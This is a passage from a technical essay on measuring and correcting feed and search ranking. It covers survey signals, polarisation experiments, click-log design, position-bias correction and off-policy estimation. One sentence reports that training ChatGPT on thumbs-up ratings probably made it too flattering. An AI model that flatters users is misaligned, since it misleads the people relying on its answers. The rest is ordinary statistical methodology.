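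A correlation of 0.2 between predictions and users' answers is weak but not useless. If both follow a bell curve, the predictions would put two random posts in the right order only 56% of the time. But a feed picks from the top of a long list, and the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would score about 0.35 standard deviations above average in users' actual answers. That is roughly twice the gap that Milli and colleagues found for political tweets. Several platforms reported that the same model worked better for some subjects than others, giving cats and politics as an example, so an operator may have to collect extra answers on subjects where the model performs badly.

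Even if the operator chooses at random whom to survey, the answers can be unrepresentative because users choose whether to respond. If 20% of users are unhappy with a post and 6% of them answer, compared with 2% of the happy ones, then 1,000 surveys bring 12 unhappy answers and 16 happy ones, and unhappy users appear to be 43% of the total. If the operator knows what kinds of user tend to answer, it can correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds that rarely do, but it can't correct for differences that its data doesn't capture.

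Quality labels give a post the same score whoever is viewing it. They can come from paid raters, a model trained on those raters' scores, or a simple rule, and an operator can use them to demote clickbait or copied posts. In two experiments, the effect of demotion on retention reversed over time. Facebook removed some quality terms, including the one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. Companies typically decide whether to launch a change from a test lasting one or two weeks, which would have favoured the wrong policy in both cases.

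Someone has to decide what counts as quality. To avoid leaving that decision to a few raters, a platform can look for posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Facebook's researchers found in 2020 that comments approved by a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those approved by one side only. Search engines more often rely on expert labels, which can conflict with clicks, as they do in data from the Chinese search engine Baidu.

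Explicit controls include "see less like this", muting and blocking. Cunningham and colleagues report that feedback from these controls agrees well with surveys and quality labels, but few people use them. The few who do may differ from other users, and their feedback has little effect if the system gives more weight to viewing time, which the Commission believes happens with TikTok's "not interested" button. Deliberate ratings can also mislead. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that training on thumbs-up ratings had probably helped make ChatGPT too flattering.

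User surveys cover the service as a whole, or users' wellbeing and attitudes. They are the most direct measure of many of the harms an evaluator cares about. But an answer about the past month can't easily be traced to a particular post, so it is a poor training signal. Changes to ranking also seldom shift satisfaction or wellbeing enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. They more readily shift answers about specific experiences, such as harassment.

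An operator can stop ranking by engagement for some topics and keep it for others. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health content by different rules from the rest. If the signal check fails only for politics, the natural response is to change the ranking only for politics and then check again.

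### Five other ways to rank a feed

Researchers can test such changes without a platform's help. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for alternative ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the five algorithms to the feeds of 9,386 American users on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025, which included the presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the algorithms or to a control group that kept the platforms' own order.

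The main outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party's supporters and towards the other party's. Participants rated both groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and said how comfortable they would be having friends from each party.

| Ranker | What it changed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
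| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of either party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible, politically varied sources | −0.044 SD |

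Stray and colleagues pooled all five rankers, as they had planned, and found a reduction of 0.027 SD. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points. Polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. The effect is still very small, and the statistical evidence for it is modest. The researchers had registered ten primary outcomes, and if ten independent measures each have a 5% chance of appearing significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, but the rankers share one control group, so a chance fluctuation in that group would have moved all five estimates together.

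The effect on engagement varied by platform. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X is a counterexample to the common belief that a company must already have found the ranking that keeps people on its platform longest, so pursuing any other goal will reduce that time. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers say in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they can't explain why the effect varied.

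Users reported slightly worse recent experiences with the new feeds. An index covering meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting events and content they thought bad for the world worsened by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The organisers suggest that news about the other side may be depressing, and acknowledge that they had no proper cycle of user testing. The researchers found no significant change in wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence, although trust in other people rose slightly. An operator choosing Add News would therefore reduce hostility a little but also make users a little less satisfied, and a signal check based on stated preferences would count against that choice.

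Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but the results apply only to people willing to keep such a tool. The extension also did not work on phones, where most people use social media, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

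In an earlier experiment on X, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users in the summer of 2024. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the revised paper in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. The feeds were unchanged for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved flagged posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. Each treatment had its own control group.

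Users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 points warmer toward the other party (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more felt 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation for the two opposite results together than for either alone. Users who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

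Stray and colleagues describe the 2.1 points as similar to their own 1.5, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points are a change in the gap between the parties, and part of it arose because people cooled towards their own side, so the warming towards opponents in the longer experiment was smaller than 1.5 points. Both experiments did find an effect on polarisation, whereas Stray and colleagues cite trials on Facebook, Instagram and X in which switching to chronological order left it unchanged.

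Accounts differ on whether the cleaner feed reduced engagement on X. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent or in the rates of likes and reposts, but reports on the published version describe a small drop. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that users spent less time and gave fewer likes, and ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. Rates can rise while totals fall. For example, a user who goes from liking 50 of 1,000 posts to liking 44 of 800 gives fewer likes, but their rate rises from 5% to 5.5%. An evaluator should therefore ask for both rates and totals.

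Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such rankers for everyone, because less polarised people share less polarising material and because politicians and journalists would adapt to what the feed promotes. This is plausible, but an extension installed by scattered users cannot test it. Some of the team are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky, a rival to X, where users will be able to choose such feeds. People who choose a calmer feed may well differ from those who don't, so researchers will still need to assign feeds at random to measure their effect.

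## Logging clicks so that their biases can be corrected

Even when clicks are the right target, position bias can distort the log, as it did in the two-result example. An analyst can correct for this if the system recorded certain facts when it served the page. Some of those facts cannot be reconstructed later.

### What each record must hold

Take a search engine that varies its results slightly. In a random 10% of searches it swaps the top result with one of the other nine on the page, each equally likely. A complete record of one such search might look like this:

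| Field | Example | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Query or context | "paracetamol dose", on a phone, at 21:40 | To run the same request through a new model |
| Candidates | The 300 pages that retrieval returned | To know what else the ranking could have chosen |
| Positions | All ten results in order, with the usual fourth result on top | To estimate how likely the user was to look at each one |
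| Probability of being shown | 1.1% for this swap | To correct for the engine's preference for some orders |
| Model version | Retrieval model, ranking model and weights of 3 November | To keep data from different logging policies apart |
| Outcome | A click at rank 2, a return after 40 seconds, no other clicks | To train and test the next model |

The engine can calculate the 1.1% exactly (10% divided by nine) because its own random draw produced the swap. An analyst who sees only the page can't tell a random swap from a deliberate change in the ranking. Researchers use "propensity" both for this number, which is the chance that the engine displayed a result in a given place, and for the chance that the user looked at the result. The engine can record the chance of display, which analysts also need for weighting old data by the ratio of two policies' probabilities, but the chance of looking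 has to come from an experiment or a model.

Baidu released 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, but not the scores its ranker had used to order the results. de Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, therefore had to train a model to imitate the ranker before they could study its influence. On a scale where 1 means a perfect copy of the logged order, the imitation reached 0.933, compared with 0.705 for a random order. That is close, but the imitation would have been unnecessary if Baidu had included the ranker's score for each result in the data.

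The record should keep the context exactly as the model received it. X's model, for example, uses a list of the user's latest activity. If an analyst rebuilds that list a month later, it may include posts the user liked after the session, which would make a model tested on it seem better than it is.

The logged positions should count every item on the page, including boxes that are not ordinary results. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) found that more than 20% of the items in the Baidu data were placeholders, either a "what other people searched" box or an entry with only a dash for a title. They removed these items but kept the remaining results at their original ranks, since a user who reached the result in fourth place had still scrolled past the box in third.

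Searches without clicks belong in the log too, because a model trained only on sessions with clicks will overestimate how often people click. Only 46.6% of the Baidu sessions contain a click. Some researchers discard the rest, as *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) does, but Hager and colleagues kept them to avoid this overestimate.

Information about the user is harder to share. The Baidu data contain none, according to *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025), so outsiders can't use them to check whether some groups of users scroll further than others. An operator can check this internally, and should if it has made a separate claim about harm to a group such as minors.

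### Dividing each click by the chance of looking

The correction follows from the examination model introduced earlier. Write *p* for the chance that a user looks at a given rank and *r* for the chance that a user who looks at the result clicks it. Then

P(click) = *p* × *r*

The analyst wants *r*, but the log gives only clicks. Suppose each click counts as 1/*p* instead of 1, and each display without a click still counts as 0. The average count per display is then

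(*p* × *r*) × (1/*p*) = *r*

In the two-result example, A's 400 clicks at rank 1 still count as 400. Each of B's 200 clicks at rank 2 counts as 1/0.5, or 2, so B's total is also 400. In effect, each person who clicked B also represents one person who would have clicked it but never looked that far down.

Joachims and colleagues build these weights into training, which penalizes the model more for ranking a clicked result too low if users rarely looked at the position where it appeared. Their method requires the probability that a user looked at a result only for results that were clicked, so nobody has to decide whether a missing click meant "no" or "never saw it".

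The correction makes the estimates less precise. Over 1,000 searches, chance alone moves A's count of 400 by about 15 in either direction, but B's corrected count by about 25. At a rank where only 5% of users look, an equally good result would get about 20 clicks, each counting as 20, and the corrected total would vary by almost 90. Analysts therefore often set a minimum value for *p*, such as 10%. With that floor, the same 20 clicks count as 200, half the true figure. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, finds it surprising that so many papers present a provably unbiased method and then make it biased by using a floor in their experiments.

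Joachims and colleagues tested this trade-off by simulating clicks on search results that experts had graded. With little data, the uncorrected model did better than the corrected model that had no floor. As the data grew, the uncorrected model hardly improved, while the corrected one approached the quality of a model trained on all the expert grades.

Correcting for bias can still help when many clicks are mistakes. In one simulation, almost 60% of all clicks fell on irrelevant results, yet the corrected model had a larger advantage than it did with clean data. If users who look at an irrelevant result click it by mistake equally often at every rank, the mistakes shrink the differences between results but don't change their order.

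Dividing a result's click rate by the chance that users looked at it fails to correct the bias when mistaken clicks depend on rank. Suppose 10% of users click whatever is on top because they trust the search engine, and the others judge the result on its merits. If 40% of those others click the top result, its click rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 46%. Every user looks at rank 1, so the division leaves the rate at 46%. The analyst has to subtract 10 percentage points first and then divide by 0.9, which gives 40%.

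Oosterhuis proves that corrections of this kind can be unbiased only if the chance of a click at each rank is a constant plus a multiple of relevance, as it is here. If users far down the page clicked only on outstanding results, so that the click rate followed the square of relevance, results that deserve 20%, 40% and 80% would get 4%, 16% and 64%, and no single subtraction and division could correct all three. Most methods are even less flexible. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) observes that they usually handle one kind of bias and reduce user behaviour to a single number.

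### Measuring attention by swapping results

An operator can find out how often users look at each rank by randomly changing where the same result appears. Result A gets clicks at a rate of *p*₁ × *r* at rank 1 and *p*₂ × *r* when a random swap moves it to rank 2. Dividing the second rate by the first removes *r*, so the operator doesn't need to know how good A is. In the example, the rates are 40% at rank 1 and 20% at rank 2, so users look at rank 2 half as often as at rank 1. The ratio is enough because multiplying every rank's chance of being looked at by the same constant would not change which result comes out ahead.

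Joachims and colleagues estimated how likely users were to look at each rank on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, before showing each page, they swapped the top result with the one at a random rank between 1 and 21. Because the estimates were noisy, they blended them with the overall click rate at each rank. The lowest estimated chance of looking was about 12% of the chance at rank 1. Click rates also fall because lower results tend to be worse, so the blending probably underestimates the chance of looking at low ranks. In the team's simulations, underestimating small chances did more harm than overestimating them.

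They then used the estimated weights to train a model on 21 days of ordinary clicks. They tested it by interleaving, which mixes the results of two rankings on one page and compares how many clicks each ranking gets. The corrected model beat the hand-tuned production ranking on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a model trained on the same clicks without correction, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Both results are statistically significant and come from real users, but they cover one small search engine and a few hundred queries.

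Swaps make some searches worse. Joachims and colleagues acknowledge this but give no figure for their own users, so an operator has to estimate the loss for its own system. Suppose that every user looks at the top result and a fifth look at rank 8. Of the users who see each result, 40% click the one normally ranked first and 10% click the one normally ranked eighth. Together the two results normally get 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 clicks per search. Swapping them reduces this to 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18, a loss of more than half, but if the engine makes this swap in only 1% of searches, the average loss is about 0.6%.

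For some queries, swapping results can do much more harm than losing clicks. If somebody asks for the dose of a medicine, a swap could put a wrong answer on top. The operator can exclude such queries from the swaps and use the chance that a user looks at a result, as measured on other queries, but this assumes that people with medical questions scroll the same way as everyone else.

Swapping only neighbouring results disrupts the rankings less, and the operator can multiply the ratios between neighbouring ranks to compare ranks further apart. If users look at rank 2 half as often as rank 1, and rank 3 80% as often as rank 2, then they look at rank 3 40% as often as rank 1. However, errors accumulate further down the page. Some analysts avoid new swaps and use results that appeared at different ranks in earlier A/B tests. This works only if the differences in rank had nothing to do with demand.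 An engine might show a page about a football match at rank 6 in the week before and at rank 1 on the day, when more people want it anyway. The change in clicks would then exaggerate the effect of position.

Avoiding live experiments can still put users at risk. Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019), in *To Model or to Intervene*, compared models trained on old logs with models that learn by varying live results. The second approach can show users poor results, but when clicks were very noisy, a model trained only on logs could also make users' experience worse after release.

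Swapping results doesn't help an item that retrieval leaves out, like result C earlier, because swaps only rearrange the candidates that retrieval has chosen. Retrieval must therefore include some random items, and the ranking stage must let them through, since it could otherwise put them all at the bottom. One solution is to reserve a low place on a small share of pages for an item from outside the usual candidates. Drawing that item at random from the whole catalogue would be wasteful. If a feed with a million videos serves a million pages a day and reserves a place on 1% of them, each video appears once every 100 days on average, usually to somebody who has no interest in it. Drawing from the 5,000 videos just below retrieval's cut-off gives more useful data, but videos further down still have no chance of being shown.

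Even then, if a page has a reserved place, each of those 5,000 videos has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of filling it, so a single click would have to count as 5,000. Such data can show whether retrieval systematically misses, say, videos in a minority language, but not whether one particular video is good.

### When one model estimates both relevance and position

Many companies train one model to estimate both relevance and the effect of position. Engineers call it a two-tower model, but it differs from X's retrieval model of the same name. One tower scores a result's relevance from its content, and the other scores the effect of its position. During training, the model adds the two scores to predict clicks. The live system uses only the relevance tower. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) mentions applications at YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex.

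The model's formula is

P(click) = σ(position score + relevance score), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

It is easier to follow in odds, meaning the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. Adding the scores amounts to multiplying a position factor by a relevance factor. In the example, A's click rate of 40% at rank 1 corresponds to odds of 2/3, and B's 20% at rank 2 to odds of 1/4. If the factor for rank 1 is 1, the log is compatible with any of these explanations:

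| Position factor for rank 2 | B's click rate if it were at rank 1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | A is better |
| 0.375 | 40% | They are equally good |
| 0.125 | 67% | B is better |

All three predict the logged clicks exactly, so more data of the same kind can't show which is right, but a single kind of swap can. If A is clicked 20% of the time at rank 2, its odds of a click fall from 2/3 to 1/4, so the factor must be (1/4) / (2/3) = 0.375.

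Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke describe when such a model has only one solution. If the model has a separate relevance score for every pair of query and document, some documents must appear at more than one rank, and these appearances must link all the ranks. For example, if documents are swapped only between ranks 1 and 2 and between ranks 3 and 4, nothing connects the two pairs of ranks, so we cannot tell from the log whether ranks 3 and 4 get few clicks because users rarely look there or because the results are poor.

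A model that scores documents by their features, such as how well their words match the query, doesn't need swaps if similar documents appear at different ranks. Suppose two documents at ranks 1 and 2 have nearly the same features. If small differences in features can cause only small differences in relevance, most of the gap in clicks must come from position. The researchers prove a bound on the remaining error. If the documents' features are 0.1 apart and the relevance score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the relative position factor can be wrong by a factor of at most about 1.2.

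Adding features makes this harder, because documents that match on ten features may differ on the next hundred. Adding other causes of bias also makes it harder, because similar documents have to link every combination of them. Five positions, three types of content and two types of device give 30 combinations.

Earlier research had reported that two-tower models trained on clicks got worse as the logging policy got better at putting relevant results on top. If this were generally true, every successful release would worsen the training data for the next. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke find that the logging policy has no effect on the result if a unique solution exists and the model can describe users' behaviour perfectly. But if the model makes errors that are related to where the policy places results, the policy makes those errors worse.

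Suppose now that everyone in the two-result log looks at both ranks, and A really is twice as popular because it comes from a publisher that people trust. The production policy uses the publisher's name, so it puts A on top. The new model doesn't use the name, and A and B are identical on every feature it does use. The log again contains 400 clicks on A and 200 on B. Since the model must give both results the same relevance score, training attributes the whole difference to position, and the correction erases a real difference in quality. If the engine had ordered the two at random, each rank would have averaged a 30% click rate, and the model would have found no position effect. It still could not have distinguished A from B, but it would not have learned a false position effect and applied it to every other query.

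The researchers reproduced such errors in simulations based on data from Microsoft's search engine Bing. In one, the logging policy used 136 features and the new model only 100. In another, users' preferences followed a curved pattern, but the model could only fit a straight line. The estimated position effects became less accurate as the logged rankings became less random, and some error remained even with fully random rankings. A third simulation sorted results directly by experts' grades, as some earlier studies had done, although the model's features can't fully predict those grades. Sorting with a trained ranker instead greatly reduced the error, so part of the concern came from how researchers had set up their tests.

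A partial remedy is to weight each displayed result by one over its probability of appearing at that rank, which is one reason to record that probability. In the simulations, this removed the extra distortion whenever the rankings contained some randomness, but it did not help when the policy always gave the same order. The simulated users also clicked according to the two-tower formula, and real users may not. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke advise operators to study real users' behaviour with randomised experiments and to check regularly whether the model's errors in predicting clicks are related to where the logging policy places results.

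### The test on Baidu's data

Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on simulated clicks. The Baidu data allow a test on real ones, because they also include about 7,000 queries whose results experts graded from 0 to 4. Baidu's researchers compared four corrections in 2022 and found that, overall, none clearly beat a model trained on raw clicks. But Hager and colleagues discovered that a random order scored higher than every model in that experiment, and that the weights for position came from a software library rather than from Baidu's users.

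They therefore repeated the comparison using about 1.8 million search sessions, six corrections and three uncorrected methods. Their main measure was discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which adds up the experts' grades for the first ten results and gives less weight to lower ranks. The table shows the scores for models whose input came from a language model the team had trained on the Baidu data. The model in each row was trained to minimise a different formula.

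| Training formula | Raw clicks | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 (click weighting), 7.64 (two-tower), 7.66 (RegressionEM) |
| Whole list, softmax | 7.84 | 7.89 (click weighting), 7.89 (dual learning) |
| Whole list, LambdaRank | 8.23 | 8.22 (pairwise debiasing) |

RegressionEM alternates between estimating which results users looked at and estimating relevance. Dual learning estimates both at once, using each to correct the other. Pairwise debiasing weights pairs of clicked and unclicked results. None of the corrections changed the score by much more than 0.1, but changing the training formula raised it by up to 0.7.

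The team also trained whole language models from scratch. The two-tower correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, but click weighting on separate results lowered it to 6.30, below the 6.69 of a random order. The best of these models was trained on raw clicks and scored 8.48.

BM25, a formula from the 1990s that doesn't learn from clicks, scored 9.54. It counts how often the query's words occur in a document, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for the document's length. The best click-trained model improved on the random order by only about 63% as much as BM25 did. Some of the models had the BM25 score among their inputs, but after training on clicks they still ranked documents worse than BM25 alone.

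Baidu's users clearly have a position bias, so a lack of bias does not explain the result. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* simulated clicks at rates very close to those in the real logs: 42% at rank 1, 16% at rank 2 and 4% at rank 10. Hager and colleagues estimated the chance that users look at each rank in four ways, which broadly agreed. The corrected models that treat each result separately also predicted clicks better than the uncorrected ones, but they did not produce better rankings by the experts' standards. Because the four estimates broadly agree, it is also unlikely that many solutions fit the data, although the changes in rank used to make the estimates were probably not random.

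Users may behave in more complicated ways than the examination model allows, for instance by trusting the top result or comparing neighbouring results. In other studies, though, even an oversimplified model of users improved rankings somewhat.

A mismatch between training and test data seems to me a stronger candidate.

The models learned from the ten results that users saw, but experts graded documents drawn from the top 1,000 candidates, many of them presumably poor. A model trained on first-page clicks learns to choose between good results, while its test score depends mostly on separating good results from bad ones, which word matching does well. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the training data.

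*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers trained ranking models on either clicks or relevance labels from a language model, using another public dataset and data from Baidu. When they added truly irrelevant documents to the training data, the click-trained models got better at both rejecting irrelevant documents and ordering relevant ones.

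The experts and the users may also have wanted different things. Yu and colleagues found that click-trained models were better at detecting a page's authority and quality, while models trained on the language model's labels were better at matching the meaning of the query. Clicks worked better for frequent queries and labels for rarer ones, and combining the two improved results for both kinds of query. If so, some of BM25's advantage reflects what the experts graded rather than a failure of clicks.

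The study by de Haan and Hager, which shares an author and its processed data with the reanalysis, is the closest thing to a replication. They used a version of DCG scaled so that a perfect order scores 1. A two-tower model scored 0.375 and a model trained on raw clicks scored 0.366, a gain they describe as small but significant. They also tested whether the logging policy had distorted the two-tower model. Two published remedies for that problem lowered its score to 0.369 and 0.366.

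A model trained on the experts' grades reached 0.539. It had the advantage of learning from the same kind of grades and documents as those in the test. Its lead was largest on queries that the logging policy had also handled badly, perhaps because users were never shown the best pages for those queries and so could not click on them.

Hager and colleagues call for data that combine clicks and expert grades for the same queries. A search company can create such data from its own log by having experts grade the results that users saw and a sample of the recorded candidates that they did not see. If correcting for click bias improves the order of the results users saw but not of the unseen candidates, the training data cover too narrow a range of results. If the corrected model predicts clicks accurately after random swaps but still disagrees with the experts about the results users saw, users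 and experts are probably judging by different standards.

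## Estimating a new policy from old logs

Before showing a new policy to users, an operator would like to know how many clicks it would get, but the log records only how users reacted to the old policy's choices. If the old policy chose with some randomness and the system recorded the probabilities, an analyst can weight the logged events so that they resemble what the new policy would have produced. Researchers call this off-policy estimation. An operator can use it to reject bad policies without exposing users to them, but many logs do not meet its conditions.

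### Reweighting the log

The standard estimator, inverse propensity scoring, is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (new policy's probability / logging policy's probability) × outcome

The sum runs over the N logged events. For each event, the two probabilities are each policy's chance of showing the item the user saw, given the same context. The outcome can be a click, a minute of viewing or a complaint.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 displays of two items, X and Y:

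| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks | 90 | 15 |
| Logging policy's probability | 90% | 10% |
| New policy's probability | 20% | 80% |
| Weight | 0.22 | 8 |
| Weighted clicks | 20 | 120 |

The weighted clicks add up to 140, so the estimated click rate of the new policy is 14%, compared with 10.5% for the old one.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average over many such logs, if the recorded probabilities are correct, the new policy shows only items that the logging policy could have shown, and users respond to an item the same way whichever policy chose it. A log from before a change in users' tastes would violate the last condition.

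A method that is right on average can still give an unreliable estimate from a single log. Here 15 clicks on Y supply 120 of the 140 weighted clicks. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this log it is 1,000² / 6,444, or about 155, so the 1,000 displays give roughly the same precision as 155 displays chosen by the new policy. The 95% interval for the new policy's click rate runs from about 8% to 20%, which includes the old policy's 10.5%. The estimated gain of 3.5 percentage points has an interval from −2 to 9, so we can't tell from this log which policy is better.

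A log ten times as long with the same proportions would narrow the interval to about 12% to 16%, enough to favour the new policy. More randomness in the old policy would also have helped, since the effective sample would have been about 735 if it had shown X and Y equally often.

Rare harms are harder to estimate than clicks. Suppose 1 in 1,000 displays of Y leads to a complaint. A log with 100 displays of Y has about a 90% chance of containing no complaints about Y, and the estimator would then predict none under the new policy. But the new policy would show Y eight times as often, which would lead to eight times as many complaints about it.

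### Reducing the noise

Analysts can reduce the noise by clipping, which replaces any weight above a maximum *M* with *M*. A lower maximum makes the estimate steadier but also lowers it, as *Offline Evaluation of Ranking Policies with Click Models* (Li, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2018) explains. The minimum value for *p* in the previous section involves the same trade-off. With *M* = 5, the 15 clicks on Y count as 75, and the interval shrinks to about 6% to 13%. But the estimate falls to 9.5%, so clipping alone makes the new policy look worse than the old one, which has a rate of 10.5%.

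Clipping lowers the estimate for policies that differ from the old one, so if the outcome is a harm, these policies look safer than they are. An evaluator should therefore ask for the estimate at several values of *M* and be suspicious of any conclusion that holds at only one.

Self-normalisation divides the weighted clicks by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of events. In the example, the weights add up to exactly 1,000, so the estimate stays the same. Suppose, though, that by chance the old policy had shown Y 120 times instead of 100, with the same click rates of 10% for X and 15% for Y. The plain estimate would rise to 16.4% only because Y came up more often than expected. The weights would add up to 1,156, and dividing by that gives 14.2%. Unlike the plain estimate, a self-normalised click rate also can't exceed 100%. Self-normalisation does introduce a small bias, which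 disappears as the log grows.

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model that predicts the outcome for every item and uses the log to correct the predictions:

estimate = average predicted outcome under the new policy + (1/N) × Σ weight × (outcome − predicted outcome)

Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 10% for X and 12% for Y. The predictions alone give the new policy a click rate of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 12%, or 11.6%. The log has three more clicks on Y than the model predicted, and each counts eight times, which adds 2.4 points and brings the estimate back to 14%. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are correct.

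In this example the predictions hardly reduce the noise, and the interval still runs from 8.4% to 19.6%. Most of the noise comes from individual decisions to click or not, and a model can predict that 12% or 15% of people will click Y but not which people will. Predictions help more when the model can account for more of the variation in outcomes.

Bad predictions can also produce a bad policy. In *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024) trained ranking models on up to a billion simulated clicks. Models trained with the doubly robust estimator came close to the best achievable ranking with far fewer clicks than those trained with plain weighting. But with fewer than about 100,000 clicks, the doubly robust models ranked much worse than the production policy that had supplied the log, probably because the predictions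 were still poor.

### From single items to whole pages

A search engine chooses a whole page of results. Ten results can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so a log will rarely contain the exact page that a new policy would show, and the weights for whole pages become very large. Analysts avoid this problem by making assumptions about how users click.

One such assumption is the examination model from the previous section. Under this model, the weight for a clicked result is the chance that users look at it under the new policy divided by the chance under the old one. In the two-result example, users always look at rank 1 and look at rank 2 half the time. If a new policy puts B on top, A's 400 clicks each count as 0.5 and B's 200 each count as 2. The estimated total is 600 clicks per 1,000 searches, the same as under the old order. This estimate is correct even though no user ever saw B on top,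 because A and B are equally good.

Li and colleagues used logs from the search engine Yandex to test a less restrictive assumption, that the chance of a click depends only on the item and its position. They estimated each day's clicks from the other 26 days and compared the estimate with the actual clicks. When the maximum weight was 100 or more, the error for the first three results of the 100 most frequent queries was at least 46% lower than with weights for whole lists.

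A much simpler method, which assumes that the new policy will get as many clicks as the old one, did nearly as well. The item-and-position estimator beat it by only about 12.5% on the same task. When the researchers counted clicks on all ten results, the improvement almost vanished, because the total number of clicks changed little from day to day. An evaluator should therefore compare any estimator with the assumption of no change. The test was also much easier than judging a redesigned ranking model, because its "new policy" was the same search engine on another day.

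### Items that the old policy never showed

A log says nothing about an item that the logging policy could not have shown. Suppose the new policy comes with a new retrieval model and would show X 14% of the time, Y 56% and a third item, Z, 30%. The old retrieval model never returned Z. Each estimator fills the gap with a different assumption:

| Estimator | Estimate | What it assumes about Z |
|---|---|---|
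| Plain weighting | 9.8% | Nobody would click it |
| Self-normalised | 14% | Users would click it as often as the new policy's other choices |
| Doubly robust, with a model that predicts 25% for Z | 17.3% | The model is right |

The log can't show which is closest. Even if we knew the click rates of X and Y exactly, the new policy's rate could be anywhere from 9.8% to 39.8%. More data from the old policy would not narrow this range. If the outcome were complaints instead of clicks, plain weighting would count complaints about Z as zero.

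This problem is easy to detect. The weights in a log should average about 1, but here they average 0.7 because 30% of the new policy's displays have no counterpart in the log. An evaluator can also run the new policy on logged requests and count how often it picks something the old policy could not have shown. If Z took only 1% of displays, the gap would matter little, because even the most extreme assumptions about Z would change the estimate by only one percentage point. At 30%, the operator has to collect data on Z, either by reserving a few random places for such items or by running a live experiment.

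Operators often release a new retrieval model because it finds items that the old one missed. Offline estimates will then be least informative about the part of the system that has changed most. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is also unsuitable for queries absent from the log, and they expect it to do poorly on infrequent ones.

### Updates with a safety guarantee

Researchers have built methods for updating a ranking policy that are intended to guarantee the new policy is no worse than the old one. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, calls a new policy safe if it performs at least as well as the production policy. Performance here means clicks or relevance, so a policy that is safe in this sense can still exceed a limit on weight-loss videos.

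The simplest method computes confidence bounds and keeps the old policy unless the new one is clearly better. In the X/Y example, this method keeps the old policy after 1,000 displays, because the new one could lose up to 2 points, but switches after 10,000 displays with the same proportions. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) cites two earlier methods that choose between finished policies this way. The paper's own method limits how far the policy can change during training, allowing larger changes when the evidence is stronger.

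Training maximises

estimated clicks − √( (T/N) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × D )

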